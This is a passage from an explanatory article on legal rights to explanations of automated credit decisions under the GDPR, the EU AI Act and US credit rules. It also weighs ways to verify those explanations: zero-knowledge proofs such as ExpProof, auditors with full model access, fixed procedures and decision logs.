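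Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC concludes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right does. For credit, the Consumer Credit Directive overlaps with both. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* finds the directive's language similar enough to the GDPR's to make the GDPR an important guide to what explanations under the directive must contain, though not everyone agrees.

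Article 86 took effect with most of the AI Act on 2 August 2026, but its practical reach is unclear. A week earlier, the European Union had amended the Act to postpone the rules that classify high-risk systems and set requirements for them. For the listed systems, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it kept its original date.

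People have a right to explanations of decisions based on high-risk systems more than a year before the rules that define such systems apply. Two readings of this gap seem defensible. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk systems, which already exists.

Under the amended Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption is worded broadly enough to include organisations that use such systems, so a lender that kept its old credit model might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. That could depend on whether a court regards routine retraining as a significant design change. Organisations that supply or use systems intended for public authorities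 must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

Nobody has to check these explanations before they are sent. A person who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. BEUC wants explanations to help people recognise breaches, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain. This relies heavily on the suspected organisation, because a bank that had broken the rules would have to write the explanation that revealed the breach.

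Not all of the authorities are in place. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appeared, only a limited number of countries, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had officially named a contact point. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination laws can request documents that companies keep under the Act, and the market surveillance authority must help them obtain them. These documents may show how a company tested its model, but they are a poor substitute for running the model on an applicant's file.

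### American notices

US law is narrower in scope but more specific about credit. The credit regulations themselves require lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, so this duty does not depend on the guidance regulators issue or withdraw about particular technologies. An applicant whose notice left out her age could have two complaints, one about the age rule and one about the missing reason. To prove either, she would need the lender's records, which a regulator can examine and a court can order the lender to produce.

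| Law | What the organisation must explain | Who receives it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The person who asks | A data protection authority or a court |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The affected person who asks | A market surveillance authority or a court |
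| US credit regulations | The principal reasons for the refusal | The refused applicant | A regulator or a court |

Under all three, no one checks an explanation until someone complains or a regulator investigates. People in other countries may have no right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that India's data protection law entitles people to a summary of their data and its processing, but not to an explanation of a decision.

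### Proving an explanation without showing the model

Providers often object that checking an explanation would expose their trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof avoids part of this problem by letting them convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. His friend then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

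*ExpProof* uses a more complicated proof of this kind for explanations by LIME, the method that invents applicants similar to the real one and fits a simple model to the decisions about them. It works as follows:

1. The lender calculates a short string from its model's learned values and publishes it. This is called a commitment. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the lender can't later find a different model that matches it. The lender also fixes LIME's settings and commits to a secret random number.
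2. The applicant submits her file, along with a random number of her own.
3. The lender combines the two numbers to generate the invented applicants. Because neither side controls the combination, the lender can't keep rerunning LIME until chance produces an explanation it likes.
4. The lender runs the model on the real and the invented applicants and fits LIME's linear model. It sends the applicant the decision, the explanation and a proof that it followed the procedure.
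5. Software on the applicant's side checks the proof against the published string.

The proof also uses a mathematical shortcut. Finding the best linear model takes many steps, and it would be slow to prove each of them, so the lender only proves that its answer is close to the best one. Let *l*(*w*) be the score that LIME tries to minimise, which combines the linear model's errors with a penalty for large coefficients *w*, and let *w*\* be the best possible coefficients. A related calculation gives a number *g* that is never greater than *l*(*w*\*). Therefore,

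> if *l*(*w*) − *g* ≤ ε, then *l*(*w*) − *l*(*w*\*) ≤ ε.

The lender can prove the first inequality without knowing *w*\*, and the second then follows.

The researchers tested the system on three standard datasets, two of them about credit. With small neural networks, a server with 64 processors took up to 1.5 minutes to produce a proof. Each proof was 13 kilobytes, and the recipient could check it in 0.12 seconds. At 1.5 minutes each, proving every explanation for a lender that makes 500,000 decisions a year would take about 12,500 server hours, which two such servers could complete within the year.

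Real models would probably cost more because the tests were small. The test networks had two layers of 16 units each, the other test models had five or six decision trees, and LIME used only 300 invented applicants. The proof software can't handle ordinary decimals, so the researchers had to round the networks' values. Rounding lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and for a large lender the extra wrong decisions could cost more than the servers.

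### What a valid proof leaves open

*ExpProof* guarantees that the lender ran LIME correctly on the model it had committed to, but not that LIME describes the model well. In the earlier example, LIME gives every feature a score of zero if it uses only invented applicants very similar to the 62-year-old. If the lender had fixed such a narrow range in advance, the applicant would receive a valid proof of an uninformative explanation.

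The researchers also built a version that addresses this weakness. It searches in several random directions for the nearest invented applicant who would get the opposite decision, and runs LIME around that applicant instead. For the 62-year-old, that would probably be someone just under 60, so the explanation would give her age a score. In the tests, generating each proof took 4.85 minutes with this version instead of 1.17, and checking it took 0.30 seconds instead of 0.11.

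A lender could still cheat by training a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless explanations. The researchers acknowledge that their system can't prevent this, and that preventing it would require a further proof about how the lender trained the model. The lender could also give different applicants strings from different models, unless it had to publish a single string for everyone to see. The proof can also be valid even if the model is unfair.

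The commitment may be more useful than the proof about LIME, because it could stop a lender from answering test queries with a cleaner model than the one it uses for real decisions. If the lender had to prove that both answers came from the same committed model, the 62-year-old could resubmit her file with an age of 59 and rely on the result. The proof would cover one extra run of the model instead of 300, so it should take much less computation. She would learn that her age made the difference without having to trust LIME or its settings. *ExpProof* did not test this use, but tools for proving single predictions already exist, and other researchers have developed proofs of a secret model's accuracy and fairness.

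### Auditors with full access

An auditor who has the model can make the same comparison for any applicant and choose which features to vary. She doesn't have to collect the hundreds of thousands of cases that an outsider may need, and she can look for an age condition that no applicant has thought to ask about. If she also has repayment records, she can check how often the applicants the model approved repaid their loans.

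The researchers who bought their own Facebook advertisements had similar inside knowledge, which is how they could see what the explanations left out.

But an auditor can only examine the model that the provider gives her, and the provider might use a different one or change it after she leaves. A commitment would help here too, because she could confirm that the model she examined matches the published string. An applicant with a valid proof would then know that the audited model had decided her case. This seems a better use of cryptography than proving explanations from a model that no outsider has examined.

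People also have to trust the auditor. An auditor paid by the lender may not check thoroughly, and a public authority may lack the staff or expertise. Even so, most applicants are better off relying on an auditor who can run the model than on an explanation they can't test.

### Fixed procedures and logs

Regulators could also require providers to generate explanations with a fixed procedure and fixed random seeds, to prevent the cherry-picking described earlier. This takes little effort, and an auditor can rerun the procedure to check whether she gets the same explanation. Even if she does, the explanation could still leave out the 62-year-old's age.

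A log records the file, model version, result and explanation for each decision, so people can check the decision long after the provider has replaced the model. CK's dispute lasted for years, and without a log, the evidence might be gone before a court decided what to examine.

Someone with access to the logs can also detect a misleading explanation without inspecting the model. In an earlier example, 1,000 people with enough income but savings below 20,000 apply for a loan, and 100 of them are 60 or older. The log would show 900 approvals and 100 refusals. Anyone who sorted the entries by age would see that all the refusals went to people aged 60 or older, and that low savings alone had not led to any. The Vienna expert's list of scores would have let CK do some of this checking.

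Such a log contains other people's financial details, so the lender could not just send it to an applicant. Under the EU court's ruling, the lender could give it to an authority or a court, which could sort the entries by age and tell her the result. The lender could also alter the log. Publishing a commitment to each day's entries, as with a model, would make any later change detectable. It would not reveal entries that were false from the start, though an applicant could compare her own entry with the letter she received.

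| Check | Same model used? | Explanation faithful? | Decision right? | Main cost | Whom one must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | Yes, if everyone sees the same commitment | Shows only that the lender ran the agreed method correctly | No | Over a minute of server time per explanation, even for a small model | Whoever chose the method and its settings |
| Auditor with full access | Only if she can match the model to the one in use | Yes, for definite claims that she tests | Partly, with data on outcomes | Skilled staff and protection of secrets | The auditor, and the provider to hand over the real model |
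| Fixed procedure | No | No, but it prevents selective choice | No | Little computing, but regulators must agree on rules | Whoever sets the rules and whoever reruns the procedure |
| Log of decisions | Only if it records the version reliably | Can disprove a stated reason | Partly, with data on outcomes | Storage and protection of privacy | Whoever keeps the log |

The column on whether the decision was right is the weakest. Even an auditor with every record can't count the mistaken refusals directly, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. An auditor can establish that a lender set a stricter savings rule for people over 60, but a regulator or a court has to decide whether that was legal.
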